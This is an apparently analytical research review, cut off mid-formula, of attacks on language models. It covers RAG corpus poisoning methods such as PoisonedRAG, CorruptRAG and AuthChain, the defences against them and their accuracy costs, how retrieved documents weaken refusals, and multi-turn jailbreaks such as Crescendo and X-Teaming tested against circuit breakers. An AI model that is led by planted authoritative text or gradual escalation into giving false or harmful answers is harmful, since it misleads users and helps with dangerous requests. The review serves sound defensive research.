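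Zhang and colleagues compared ten answering models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. All were substantially vulnerable on the original index. Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted noticeably better than the others, especially when the attacker wanted a specific wrong answer. All ten models date from spring 2025 or earlier, so these results are weak evidence of how newer models would do.

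The choice of retriever mattered mostly when correct texts were competing with poisoned ones to be retrieved. On the original Natural Questions index, PoisonedRAG's success varied only from 63% to 67% across Contriever, a version of Contriever further trained on MS MARCO, and ANCE. On the medium version, CorruptRAG-AS succeeded 15% of the time with Contriever, 13% with ANCE and 66% with the further-trained Contriever. An operator who swapped one standard retriever for another could therefore raise or lower the risk several-fold without knowing it.

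The similarity measure had little effect on PoisonedRAG, which succeeded 61% of the time with cosine similarity and 63% with the dot product. Phantom, a trigger-based attack that uses the retriever's parameters, never succeeded on Natural Questions with cosine similarity but succeeded 97% of the time with the dot product. Zhang and colleagues think this difference explains why Phantom first appeared to fall far short of its published results.

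They also varied k, the number of texts retrieved. On the original index, most attacks worked at every k tested because there were few correct texts to retrieve. On the enlarged sets, a larger k brought in more corrupted texts but also more correct ones, so most attacks did no better. The two CorruptRAG attacks were exceptions and did better with a larger k on the medium version.

### Systems that decide when to search, and agents

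Some RAG systems retrieve texts only when a question seems to require it. FLARE, one of the benchmark's six more elaborate RAG designs, has the model draft an answer and retrieves texts only if the model assigned the draft a low probability. On Natural Questions, FLARE cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 62% to 11% and CorruptRAG-AK's from 88% to 12%. Adaptive-RAG, which uses a separate classifier to decide whether a question needs a search, lowered PoisonedRAG's success rate only to 55%.

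FLARE is protected because it retrieves less text, but it loses useful texts as well as harmful ones. On the large version of Natural Questions, with PoisonedRAG's texts present, FLARE answered 77% of questions correctly, compared with 89% for the ordinary system. The protection should also be weakest on questions about recent or obscure facts, where retrieval helps most because the model hasn't learned the answers.

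In 2024, Zou and colleagues tested PoisonedRAG on an agent that alternates between reasoning and searching. The attack succeeded for 72% of questions from Natural Questions, 58% from HotpotQA and 52% from MS MARCO, which is 25 to 41 percentage points lower than on an ordinary RAG system. The agent writes its own search queries and can search again, so it may retrieve texts the attacker didn't plan for.

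Zhang and colleagues concluded instead that the complexity of agents does not hinder poisoning. Their agent answered commonsense questions from StrategyQA using 10,000 stored records. CorruptRAG-AK succeeded 51% of the time with GPT-4o, 66% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 94% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. But the researchers gave each corrupted record the embedding of the target question itself, so the attacker didn't have to find words that would produce a suitable vector, as an attacker who can only submit text would. StrategyQA's questions also take yes or no for an answer, so an agent that reasons badly will sometimes give the target answer without an attack. These tests measured wrong answers, so they don't show how often poisoning leads an agent to take a harmful action.

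### One document instead of five

*AuthChain*, the attack in *One Shot Dominance* (2025), uses only one corrupted document per question. The document addresses the exact question, covers every person, place and relationship the question mentions, and claims the backing of a respected institution, with a recent date. The researchers reused the 300 questions from the PoisonedRAG tests, with Contriever retrieving five texts for each. They tested six answering models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3, and the March 2025 release of DeepSeek-V3.

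| Average success over six models, one document per question | HotpotQA | MS MARCO | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuthChain | 87.0% | 81.5% | 77.8% |
| PoisonedRAG | 59.5% | 44.8% | 56.2% |

The retriever returned the AuthChain document for 91% to 98% of questions, about as often as it returned PoisonedRAG's. AuthChain's advantage therefore came after retrieval, in how often the model gave the document's wrong answer. With one text instead of five, PoisonedRAG still misled these models about half the time, which weakens the claim that it works only when corrupted texts outnumber correct ones.

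A separate experiment isolated the effect of claimed authority. The researchers took 118 HotpotQA questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without retrieval, and mixed false documents with genuine ones. When three quarters of the documents were correct, plain false documents misled GPT-4o on 2.5% of questions. Adding an institution's endorsement and a recent date raised this to 46.1%. CorruptRAG relies on a similar appeal to newer evidence. In both cases the model could not check the claim, and it often answered from the text that sounded more official or more recent rather than from several texts that agreed with each other.

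As in the PoisonedRAG tests, the judge in *One Shot Dominance* checked only whether the false answer appeared somewhere in the reply. All the questions were factual and the indexes were public, so the results don't show how well the attack would work on open-ended questions or in private collections where someone vets the contents.

### How close the tests come to real systems

An attacker first has to get the text into the index. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. That makes the threat plausible for systems that copy public sites, but it is weak evidence of the risk to a company's internal handbook, where the attacker would need an insider or an upload form.

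The tests also assume that the attacker knows the question, and researchers have checked how much its exact wording matters. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the questions, PoisonedRAG's success rate with PaLM 2 fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO. In the benchmark, PoisonedRAG's success rate after rephrasing was 62%. AuthChain's success rate fell by at most six percentage points on any combination of model and question set, and sometimes rose by a few. A rephrased question usually keeps the same names and meaning, so its embedding changes little. A question that comes at the end of a conversation is harder for the attacker, and a later section covers tests of this case.

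*Confundo* reports that chunking and rephrasing weakened the earlier attacks, and then tests corrupted texts built to survive both. This is compatible with the earlier drop from 91% to 79%, which weakened the attack but left most of it intact. The lack of chunking is the more serious omission in the PoisonedRAG tests, which put each short corrupted text into the index whole.

The dispute is also about which index is typical. In the original Natural Questions index, an attacker's text competes with about one correct text per question, and in the large version it competes with at least 30. A real collection probably covers some subjects in many documents and others in only one. For example, a company's main refund rule may appear in a dozen documents, while an exception for one country appears in a single memo. The same system could then resist an attack on the main rule but fail on the exception,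 and an average over both would hide that failure.

### Defences and what they cost

Zhang and colleagues tested seven defences against every attack. The table gives their results on the original Natural Questions index. The last column shows how many questions the system answered correctly during the PoisonedRAG attack. Without any attack or defence, it answered 82% correctly.

| Defence | How it works | PoisonedRAG success | CorruptRAG-AK success | Correct answers under PoisonedRAG |
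|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 62% | 88% | 27% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the question before the search | 62% | 83% | 25% |
| Perplexity filter | Removes texts that read unnaturally | 60% | 89% | 27% |
| Norm filter | Removes texts with unusually long embeddings | 61% | 89% | 27% |
| InstructRAG | Asks the model to explain how the texts support its answer | 57% | 62% | 39% |
| AstuteRAG | Has the model compare the texts with what it already knows | 58% | 69% | 39% |
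| RobustRAG | Answers from each text separately, then combines the answers | 31% | 26% | 43% |
| TrustRAG | Groups similar texts, removes suspicious ones, then consults the model's own knowledge | 5% | 4% | 68% |

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. A perplexity filter can catch garbled text, and on HotpotQA it cut one trigger-based attack, BadRAG, from 30% to 1%. It fails against PoisonedRAG because a language model wrote the false passages and they read like normal prose. The norm filter flags long vectors, but an attack doesn't need them when retrieval uses cosine similarity, which ignores vector length.

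InstructRAG and AstuteRAG did much better against attacks that make a system refuse. One such attack succeeded 87% of the time with no defence and at most 1% with either of them. A model can easily notice that a text telling it to refuse contains no evidence. Asking the model to explain its reasoning gives less protection against false answers, because they come with what looks like evidence. AuthChain makes false answers even harder to detect by supplying a chain of reasons. Depending on the question set, its average success rate across the six models was 39% to 46% against InstructRAG and 29% to 41% against AstuteRAG.

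TrustRAG kept PoisonedRAG's success rate to 5%, but the system answered only 68% of questions correctly, 14 percentage points below its normal level. On HotpotQA, accuracy was 60%, compared with 92% for the undefended system without an attack, and on SQuAD it was 49%, compared with 93%. Zhang and colleagues read TrustRAG's logs and found that it often removed all the retrieved texts, even when every one was genuine. In one test on the large version of HotpotQA, it removed 98% of the genuine texts. They therefore call its protection limited.

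TrustRAG's accuracy on Natural Questions also stayed between 67% and 82% under all 13 attacks. This is roughly what we would expect if the model mostly answered from memory. An operator could get much the same protection, and lose the same benefits, by switching retrieval off.

Adding correct texts compares well with any of these filters. With 30 correct texts per question and no other defence, PoisonedRAG succeeded 3% of the time, and the system answered 89% of questions correctly while under attack. CorruptRAG-AK still succeeded on one question in five. The operator also has to know in advance which questions an attacker will choose and already have the right answers.

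## Laboratory tests: retrieved documents and refusals

Retrieved text with no false claims can still do harm by leading a model to help with a request it should refuse. Researchers test for this by comparing a model's answers to the same harmful requests with and without documents. The results show that ordinary documents that nobody planted can sometimes undo a refusal. This matters for poisoning because someone who can plant a document might be able to do the same.

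### Planted documents in customised GPTs

Deng, Liu and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *PANDORA* (February 2024). They built customised versions of ChatGPT, which OpenAI calls GPTs, and supplied them with documents containing prohibited material. The tests covered adult content, abusive content, privacy violations and illegal activity. The researchers read the replies themselves and counted a reply as a success if it was relevant and detailed. The average success rate was 64.3% with GPT-3.5 and 34.8% with GPT-4. Asking ChatGPT harmful questions directly succeeded 3.0% of the time with GPT-3.5 and 1.0% with GPT-4.

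The test was small, with ten prompts per category run ten times each, and the models are now long out of date. The researchers also wrote each GPT's built-in instructions, so the gap reflects the documents and instructions together. An outsider who can only add a document to someone else's index has much less control.

### Safe documents and unsafe answers

In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (April 2025), An, Zhang and Dredze tested whether retrieval weakens refusals when the collection is clean. They put 5,592 harmful questions from nine datasets, covering 16 kinds of risk, to eleven models. Each model answered once without retrieval and once with five passages from an English Wikipedia index of about 20 million. The retriever used keywords rather than embeddings, so the results concern how models use retrieved text, not how embedding search selects it. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, judged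 the answers and agreed with another automated judge 85% of the time.

Eight of the eleven models gave unsafe answers much more often with retrieval. Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and the number of risk categories in which it gave them rose from seven to all 16.

To check whether Wikipedia itself contained the harmful answers, the researchers had two models judge the passages and then reviewed the flagged ones by hand. Only 5.3% of the sets of five passages contained a harmful answer to the question. The table gives the share of unsafe answers for seven of the models.

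| Model | No retrieval | All five passages safe | At least one passage unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Zephyr-7B | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

An unsafe passage made an unsafe answer much more likely, but such passages were so rare that 81.8% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers followed passages that were all safe. The last column probably overstates what an unsafe passage adds, because the questions that retrieved one were not a random sample. Most of the unsafe passages were about malware, a subject on which Llama-3-8B was already relatively weak.

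Gemma-7B's low rates are misleading because much of its apparent safety came from being bad at using documents. On harmless questions whose answers were in the passages, it answered only 42.5% correctly and refused 22.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest accuracy on the same questions, 77.8%, and stayed safe on the harmful ones, so a model can evidently use retrieved text well without becoming much less safe.

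An and colleagues then read a sample of the unsafe answers that followed safe passages. In some, the model put harmless information to harmful use, such as turning a passage about police tracking vehicles by GPS into advice for a driver fleeing the police. In others, the model added harmful knowledge of its own, despite instructions to use only the passages.

Even one passage noticeably changed the model's behaviour, and more passages usually made it worse. The researchers suspect that relevant passages make a topic look acceptable to the model. They also suggest that safety training doesn't fully carry over from answering bare questions to answering from sources. Both explanations fit the results, but the experiment did not test them against each other.

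### When a jailbreak meets a retriever

An and colleagues tested whether jailbreaks work better with retrieval, as they might if retrieval weakens refusals. They used GCG and AutoDAN, two methods that use full access to a model to search for extra wording that makes it comply. GCG's wording is unreadable, while AutoDAN's reads like ordinary text. For each of two models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B v0.3, the researchers chose 50 harmful questions that the model refused both with and without retrieval, then ran each method five times per question. The attacker could use the retriever but could not change the document collection.

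GCG and AutoDAN both found jailbreak prompts that worked well against Llama-3-8B without retrieval. Most of those prompts failed once the model also received retrieved passages, whether few or many. AutoDAN's readable prompts transferred slightly better than GCG's. Mistral, the less safe model, showed the same pattern with a smaller gap.

Next, the researchers included the five passages retrieved for the original question while searching for prompts. The success rate was high again until they sent the complete prompt through the retriever. The extra wording caused the retriever to return different passages, and the success rate fell. It was still higher than for prompts found without any passages.

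Combining a jailbreak with a poisoned document is difficult because the wording of a message affects both which documents are retrieved and whether the model refuses. A jailbreak prompt that works on the model without retrieval and a poisoned document that ranks highly for the plain question may each fail when used together.

Poisoning might also help the jailbreak, since an attacker who has planted a document can better predict what the model will read. These tests could not measure this effect because they kept the collection fixed. They also used single messages with optimised wording, so they provide little evidence about multi-turn jailbreaks in ordinary language. The effect of query rewriting is another uncertainty, since it may remove words meant to weaken the refusal or retrieve the document.

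### Separating the answer from the topic

In the 2025 tests, the retriever determined which questions came with unsafe passages. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (September 2026), Indira Saravanan and Fraser removed the retriever and chose the documents themselves. They tested five open models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, on 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, a Wikipedia article containing the answer, articles on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless articles. They counted a response as harmful if at least two of three safety classifiers flagged it.

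All five models gave harmful responses most often when they had the article with the answer, and least often when they had random articles. With related articles, Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B gave harmful responses at roughly the same rate as without documents, or at a lower one. Phi-4 14B's rate was slightly higher than without documents but still very low, while Qwen2.5-7B's was clearly higher.

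The researchers also measured how often a response conveyed the specific harmful content the question asked for, as judged by Claude Opus 4.7.

| Model | No documents | Article with the answer | Related articles | Random articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
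| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

These figures are higher than the harmfulness rates, partly because the classifiers did not flag some responses that presented the content as history or with an educational disclaimer. The table can also leave out harmful responses, because a response can be harmful without matching the expected answer. In one case, Qwen said the related articles lacked the requested detail and then offered harmful guidance from its own knowledge.

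The results support the 2025 study in two respects. A model that rarely gives harmful answers without retrieval may still give them often with it. Qwen was the third safest of the five models without documents, but the least safe when given either the answer or related articles. Phi and Llama were the safest with and without documents, which fits the earlier finding that models mostly keep their safety ranking when retrieval is added.

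The two studies differ on how often safe documents weaken refusals. An and colleagues found a clear increase in unsafe answers in most of their models, while only one of the five models in the later benchmark clearly showed this effect. The studies used different models, but they also used different documents. The 2025 retriever picked the closest passages it could find among 20 million. The later benchmark sometimes used articles that were only loosely related to the question. For a question about an incendiary device, they included one on a rocket launcher and one on a mortar. Closer matches might have weakened refusals more.

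The conditions differed in two other ways. A model usually received three articles when they were related or random, but only one when the article contained the answer. Its instructions were to use its own knowledge if it had no documents and to use only the documents if it had any. A model that followed these instructions would therefore give less harmful help with random articles than with no documents, even if its willingness to help had not changed.

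When given random articles, models more often declined because the documents lacked the information, not because the request was dangerous. Such refusals offer little protection in a system open to poisoning, since the model may comply once someone adds a document with the missing information.

### Knowledge, task or context

A document might turn a refusal into harmful help for at least three reasons. It may supply knowledge the model lacked. It may make the task appear to be summarising sources rather than giving dangerous help. Or the length or subject of the added context may weaken the refusal.

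Much of the jump when Indira Saravanan and Fraser supplied the answer is explained by what the model didn't know. They had a model write the questions from particular Wikipedia articles, and some ask for details that a small model may not know. Planting the answer is also the simplest form of poisoning for harmful answers, but it is of limited use to an attacker who is also the user, because they would need to obtain the dangerous information first and would mostly get the same information back. The greater risk is to other people who ask the question later.

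This can't be the whole explanation, because models also give harmful answers when given documents that argue against the request. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) paired 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real, unaltered web pages, ranging from ones that opposed the harmful behaviour to ones that enabled it. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 for a refusal to 5 for full compliance. Across eight open models, the mean score was 1.80 without a page, 2.25 with an opposing page and 2.91 with an enabling one. In a closer analysis of two Qwen2.5 models, 88% to 90% of the three-word sequences in the more harmful answers did not appear in the opposing page, so the models had apparently drawn on what they had learned in training.

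The evidence on a change of task is less clear. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) proposed it as a hypothesis in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, after testing agents that search Wikipedia or the web. Access to Wikipedia lowered GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate from 96% to 85% on one set of harmful requests and from 75% to 68% on another. In tests with Llama 3.2-3B, a single document produced most of the drop, and retrieving more documents or more accurate ones made little further difference.

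Yu and colleagues conclude that the loss of safety is largely independent of what the agent retrieves. But they varied the amount and accuracy of the retrieved text, not its relevance to the request. Their agents also had instructions to search and summarise that the models without retrieval lacked, so either the instructions or the documents could have caused the loss of safety. Agent memory may raise a similar problem. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes cases in which agents with records of harmless past work went on to behave unsafely.

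Nawal and colleagues came closer to isolating the task by giving models the same pages in different ways:

| How the model received the page | Mean harmfulness, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| No page | 1.80 |
| Pasted into the prompt | 2.47 |
| Fetched with a tool in response to the harmful request | 2.66 |
| Fetched with a tool one turn before the harmful request | 2.44 |

Pasting the page in accounts for more than three quarters of the total increase. Fetching it in response to the harmful request adds a little more, but not if the model fetches it a turn earlier. The researchers call this a commitment bias, meaning that a model that has already acted on a request is less likely to refuse it. The effect is modest, and five of the six closed models tested with opposing pages showed it, some only slightly. The sixth, DeepSeek-V3, gave more harmful answers when it had fetched the page earlier.

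Longer context alone does not seem to weaken refusals. Random articles produced the safest responses in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. In the tests by Nawal and colleagues, pages unrelated to the request gave a mean score of 1.72, slightly below the score with no page. Those pages covered other sensitive subjects, including malware for cash machines, so a page had to concern what the user was asking for, not just a dangerous topic, to have an effect.

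The tests also measured how likely a reply was to begin with a typical refusal word. For Qwen2.5-7B, an opposing page cut this probability from 0.83 to 0.18. Replacing the page's subject terms with neutral ones, while keeping its warnings, raised the probability to 0.65, and an unrelated article of the same length gave 0.77. Qwen2.5-14B behaved similarly. The subject of the page therefore matters more than its length or disapproving tone.

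The size of this effect is uncertain. The researchers used 50 requests per model, which they chose because an opposing page had already made the answers more harmful. The list of refusal words includes "I" and "Unfortunately", so the measure cannot distinguish a refusal to help from a statement that the page is not useful.

These designs provide evidence that length alone is not enough to change refusals. They can separate the effect of a related topic from that of missing knowledge, but not from that of a change of task. A relevant page both brings up the subject and gives the model something to answer from, while an irrelevant page does neither. In both studies, the prompts with documents also told the model to base its answer on them. A better test would place a relevant page in the context and then make the harmful request without mentioning the page.

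The results also vary too much between models for one average to be informative. Excluding copyright requests, the harmfulness score rose with opposing pages by only 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but by 0.39 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

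Screening the documents does not solve the problem, because many of the pages look harmless. When Llama Guard 3 checked the pages alone, it flagged 18.8% of the opposing pages and 39.4% of the most enabling ones. When it checked the request and page together, it blocked 86.1% of the harmful pairs and none of the 488 harmless ones. But when Nawal and colleagues replaced the harmful request with a neutral request to summarise the same page, it blocked only 35.0%. The filter relied mainly on harmful intent in the user's message, and a multi-turn jailbreak can spread that intent over several messages.

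## Laboratory tests: jailbreaks over several turns

A multi-turn jailbreak doesn't require retrieval. Each message can look harmless, so a filter that checks messages one at a time may miss the attack. The model's replies become part of its input at the next turn, where they can have much the same effect as the relevant web pages in the previous section. The attacker also sees each reply before choosing what to ask next.

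Crescendo, which Microsoft researchers published in April 2024, is a well-known early example of a multi-turn jailbreak. It starts with harmless questions and refers back to the model's replies, moving gradually towards an answer that the model would refuse if asked directly.

### A formal model of the conversation

Li and colleagues reviewed 45 multi-turn jailbreak methods that researchers had published by August 2026, and they describe all of them with the loop of attacker, target model and judge outlined in the first section. In symbols, the target model $V$ answers the message $q_t$ at turn $t$ with a reply $r_t$, which also depends on the conversation so far, $H_{t-1}$:

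$$r_t \sim V(\cdot \mid q_t, H_{t-1}), \qquad H_t = H_{t-1} \cup \{(q_t, r_t)\}$$

The attack succeeds if, within $N$ turns, the judge $J$ gives the output $O_t$, usually the latest reply, a high enough score for the harmful objective $T$:

$$J(O_t, T) \ge \tau \quad \text{for some } t \le N$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold the experimenter has set. Suppose the judge scores replies from 1 to 5, and five turns score 1, 2, 2, 4 and 5. With a threshold of 5 and a budget of five turns, the attack succeeds. With a budget of four turns it fails, and with a threshold of 4 it succeeds one turn earlier. The attack is equally good in all three cases.

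The experimenter gives the judge the objective. A safety monitor in a deployed system has to infer it from the data available, and how much data it needs depends on where the attacker has placed the harmful intent.

| Where the intent is organised | What the attacker does | What a monitor would have to see |
|---|---|---|
| In the dialogue | Uses earlier messages to make a later request seem reasonable | The whole session |
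| In the strategy | Keeps the objective fixed and plans or revises the route to it | Usually the whole session |
| Across branches | Explores several related conversations and uses what each one reveals | All the branches together |
| Across sessions | Gives each session one piece of the request and combines the answers elsewhere | All the sessions, linked to each other |

One method can belong in several rows. When an attacker splits a request across sessions, no single session needs to contain anything harmful. The attacker carries the pieces from one session to the next, but an agent's memory could do this automatically, as a later section discusses. Li and colleagues tested only attacks from the first two rows, because they found no implementations of the others suited to controlled tests. There is therefore the least evidence about attacks across sessions, which matter most for agents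 with memory.

### Order, length and adaptation

A multi-turn attack usually involves a longer conversation and more attempts than a single message, and either difference could explain its success. Li and colleagues compared gradual escalation with asking again after each refusal, in conversations of similar length.

| Attack success rate | Llama-3 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
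| Asking directly | 34% | 43% | 12% | 5% |
| Asking again after each refusal | 37% | 45% | 18% | 9% |
| Escalating gradually | 96% | 82% | 71% | 44% |

Merely repeating the request gained the attacker very little. But a conversation full of repeated requests presumably also contains many refusals, which may make the next refusal more likely. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the attacker's messages with that of the model's earlier replies.

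A second experiment kept the number of turns fixed and changed the order of the questions that came before the harmful request. On Llama-3, the attack succeeded 82% of the time when the questions grew steadily more harmful, 46% when mild questions were repeated, and 48% when the order was random. Li and colleagues conclude that organising the intent raises the success rate beyond the effect of length alone, and the Llama-3 result supports this.

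The results for other models are less clear. On two versions of Vicuna, repeating mild questions succeeded as often as escalating (96% and 100%), while a random order cut success to 24% and 28%. On Mistral, the random order matched escalation at 100%. Escalation was never worse than the alternatives, but some models could be jailbroken without it.

Li and colleagues also tested how much adapting helps the attacker. They used X-Teaming, an attack in which several language models plan and write the messages together, and kept the same limit on turns in every test. Against GPT-4o, a fixed plan succeeded 54% of the time, a version that used feedback to choose its strategy 64%, and the full planning system 82%. The rates for Gemini 3.1 Flash were 27%, 34% and 47%. Each step up also gave the attacker more planning resources, so adaptation may not explain the whole increase.

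### How the budget and the judge change the ranking

Published multi-turn attacks use different turn limits, retry rules and judges, so their success rates are hard to compare. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five attacks from interchangeable parts. The strategy sets the general path of the conversation, prompt generation writes each message, refinement repairs a message that failed, the judge scores the reply, and flow control determines whether to continue, retry, restart or stop.

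The researchers ran the attacks on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. In one setting, each attack kept its original configuration and had up to 50 exchanges with the target model. In the other, it had at most ten exchanges and three retries per turn, and could not restart. They also compared each attack's own judge with a stricter test, which required three judges to agree that the attack had succeeded. The table shows the results for GPT-5.

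| Attack | Original budget, own judge | Ten exchanges, own judge | Original budget, all three judges | Ten exchanges, all three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

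Crescendo rises from last place in the first column to second place in the last column. Foot-in-the-Door falls from second place to last, almost entirely because its judge counted many replies as successes that the other judges did not. Chain of Attack's results depended heavily on both its budget and its judge. On GPT-4o and two Llama-3 models, Crescendo ranked first under the strictest conditions, scoring 67.3% on GPT-4o.

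The last column is fairer than the first, but it still isn't the true rate. Requiring three judges to agree will miss some real successes, and an attacker outside the laboratory doesn't have to stop after ten exchanges.

To find out which parts of an attack matter, the researchers started from Crescendo and swapped in parts from the other attacks. Changing the prompt generator lowered success most, while changing refinement and flow control made moderate differences. The two strongest generators, from Crescendo and X-Teaming, write each message after reading the replies so far. The other three attacks plan their messages in advance and revise them only when something goes wrong. This suggests that reacting to the model helps, though the generators differ in other ways too. The researchers replaced the parts in a fixed order and didn't test every combination, so a different starting point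 might have changed how much each part appeared to matter.

Using a variety of strategies gave little advantage. X-Teaming draws on a prepared list of strategies, whereas Crescendo has one fixed strategy and varies only through random sampling. Over 15 runs per request, with the other parts kept the same, the two generators ended at similar success rates, and Crescendo's reached its rate sooner. A defender who blocks one run therefore learns little about the next, even if the attacker keeps using the same strategy.

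Zhang and colleagues then combined Crescendo's prompt generation with X-Teaming's refinement and flow control, and tested the combination on 21 models. It beat both original methods on 19. The table shows results for seven of the models, with a controlled budget and a single judge.

| Model | Combined attack | Crescendo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.2% | 21.4% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24.5% | 30.8% | 3.1% |
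| GPT-5 | 38.7% | 25.2% | 32.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.5% | 62.9% | 40.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 81.1% | 49.7% | 62.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.4% | 64.8% | 73.0% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 99.4% | 87.4% | 96.2% |

The combined attack led on every model except the two Claude models. One attack is a poor test of a model, as the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 show. X-Teaming succeeded about 3% of the time, a tenth of Crescendo's rate. For commercial models, the figures may also reflect the company's filters, so they describe the whole service rather than the model alone.

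More recent models are still vulnerable, though to different degrees. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, ran X-Teaming for five turns on the same number of HarmBench requests. It succeeded for 13.8% of them on GPT-5.6 Luna, 23.9% on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 46.5% on Gemini 3.8 Flash. Continuing the failed conversations for five more turns raised the totals to 22.0%, 34.0% and 54.7%, so success rates for these models are also hard to interpret without knowing how many turns were allowed.

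### Crescendo against circuit breakers

Circuit breakers are a defence that developers train into a model. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called internal representations. The training changes the representations of harmful content so that they no longer resemble the original model's, which interrupts the harmful output.

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) tested this defence on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They chose ten harmful objectives that the model refused when asked directly, with or without circuit breakers. One language model then ran Crescendo 20 times per objective, while another scored the replies. Each run allowed up to ten turns and ten backtracks, in which the attacker withdraws a message and tries again. The attack succeeded in 54.2% of runs against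 the model with circuit breakers, only slightly less often than against the model without them.

The 2024 paper that introduced circuit breakers reported an average success rate of 3.8% for single-turn attacks that the defence had not seen in training. Bullwinkel and colleagues take the contrast as a sign that the defence does not generalise well to conversations. Their suspicion is reasonable, but the two figures come from different studies, with different harmful requests, attacks and scoring. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that their automated scorers' results did not always match their own judgement of what counted as a successful jailbreak.

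The conversation alone cannot explain the gap in success rates, because the number of tries also matters. With ten turns and ten backtracks, an attack could send as many as 20 messages. If each message had a 3.8% chance of success and every try were independent, at least one would succeed 32% of the time in ten tries and 54% of the time in 20. This calculation overstates the effect of extra tries, because attempts at a difficult request tend to fail together and many single-turn attacks already involve a long search for the right wording.

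The researchers then examined the model's internal representations. Because they did not fully trust the automated scorers, they carried out five successful attacks by hand and studied only the final, harmful reply in each. They fed each reply back to the model, preceded by different amounts of the conversation. To interpret the representations, they trained a classifier on harmful and benign single-turn exchanges, which correctly labelled more than 99% of unseen single-turn examples.

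As the model was given more of the conversation, the classifier labelled less of its reply as harmful. The drop was usually sharpest when Bullwinkel and colleagues added the first earlier exchange. When they replaced the conversation with a direct statement of the harmful objective, the representations moved towards the harmful examples. They suggest that because no single message provides an explicitly harmful context, the model keeps treating its output as benign even after the conversation contains everything needed to produce the harmful answer.

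They also pasted each conversation, including the model's replies, into a single user message. The representations were almost identical to those from the original conversation, and the attack generally still worked. The content of the earlier replies seems to matter more than whether the model wrote them. Using a single message would not make the attack easier, because the attacker would have to write the model's replies too.

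This evidence comes from five attacks on one small model, all of which succeeded. Without failed attacks for comparison, it is hard to tell whether the shift in the representations causes the model to comply or occurs in any long conversation. The classifier might also label a reply benign only because it differs from the single-turn examples in its training data.

### How much of the history matters

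Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, studied the attacker's messages instead of the model's reply. They ran Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming against Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They paired each harmful goal with a benign goal on the same topic and used the same attack software to generate a conversation about the benign goal. They averaged the model's representations separately over the harmful and benign conversations and took the difference between the averages as a "harmfulness direction". They measured how well that direction separated new harmful conversations from new benign ones.

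The separation improved as the conversations went on. It was best when the model had the full history, and generally worse when it had only the latest message or when the researchers merged the conversation into one message. The harmfulness direction was only weakly related to the direction that separated successful attacks from failed ones, which the researchers used as a rough stand-in for refusal.

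This result may be compatible with that of Bullwinkel and colleagues, who saw the harmful reply look more benign as the conversation grew. The two seem to conflict, but the studies measured different text in different ways. The attacker's messages may carry an increasingly clear signal of harm without triggering a refusal, while a classifier trained on single messages may rate the reply as harmless. Husieva and Alvarez therefore argue that multi-turn attacks do not work by hiding the harm from the model.

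Their evidence for that is suggestive at best. As they acknowledge, later messages may be more explicit, which would make them easier for any reader to tell apart. The researchers could separate the two groups using the model's representations, but this doesn't show that the model uses that information. All three models are also small, and the researchers did not try changing the representations to see whether refusals changed too.

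Wei and colleagues tested the role of history more directly, by removing some of it. They took attacks that had already succeeded, dropped the earliest messages, and sent the rest unchanged in a new conversation, where the target model wrote fresh replies. The effective horizon is the smallest number of final messages that still does the job:

$$H_{\text{eff}} = \min\{k : \tilde{v}_k \ge v - \epsilon\}$$

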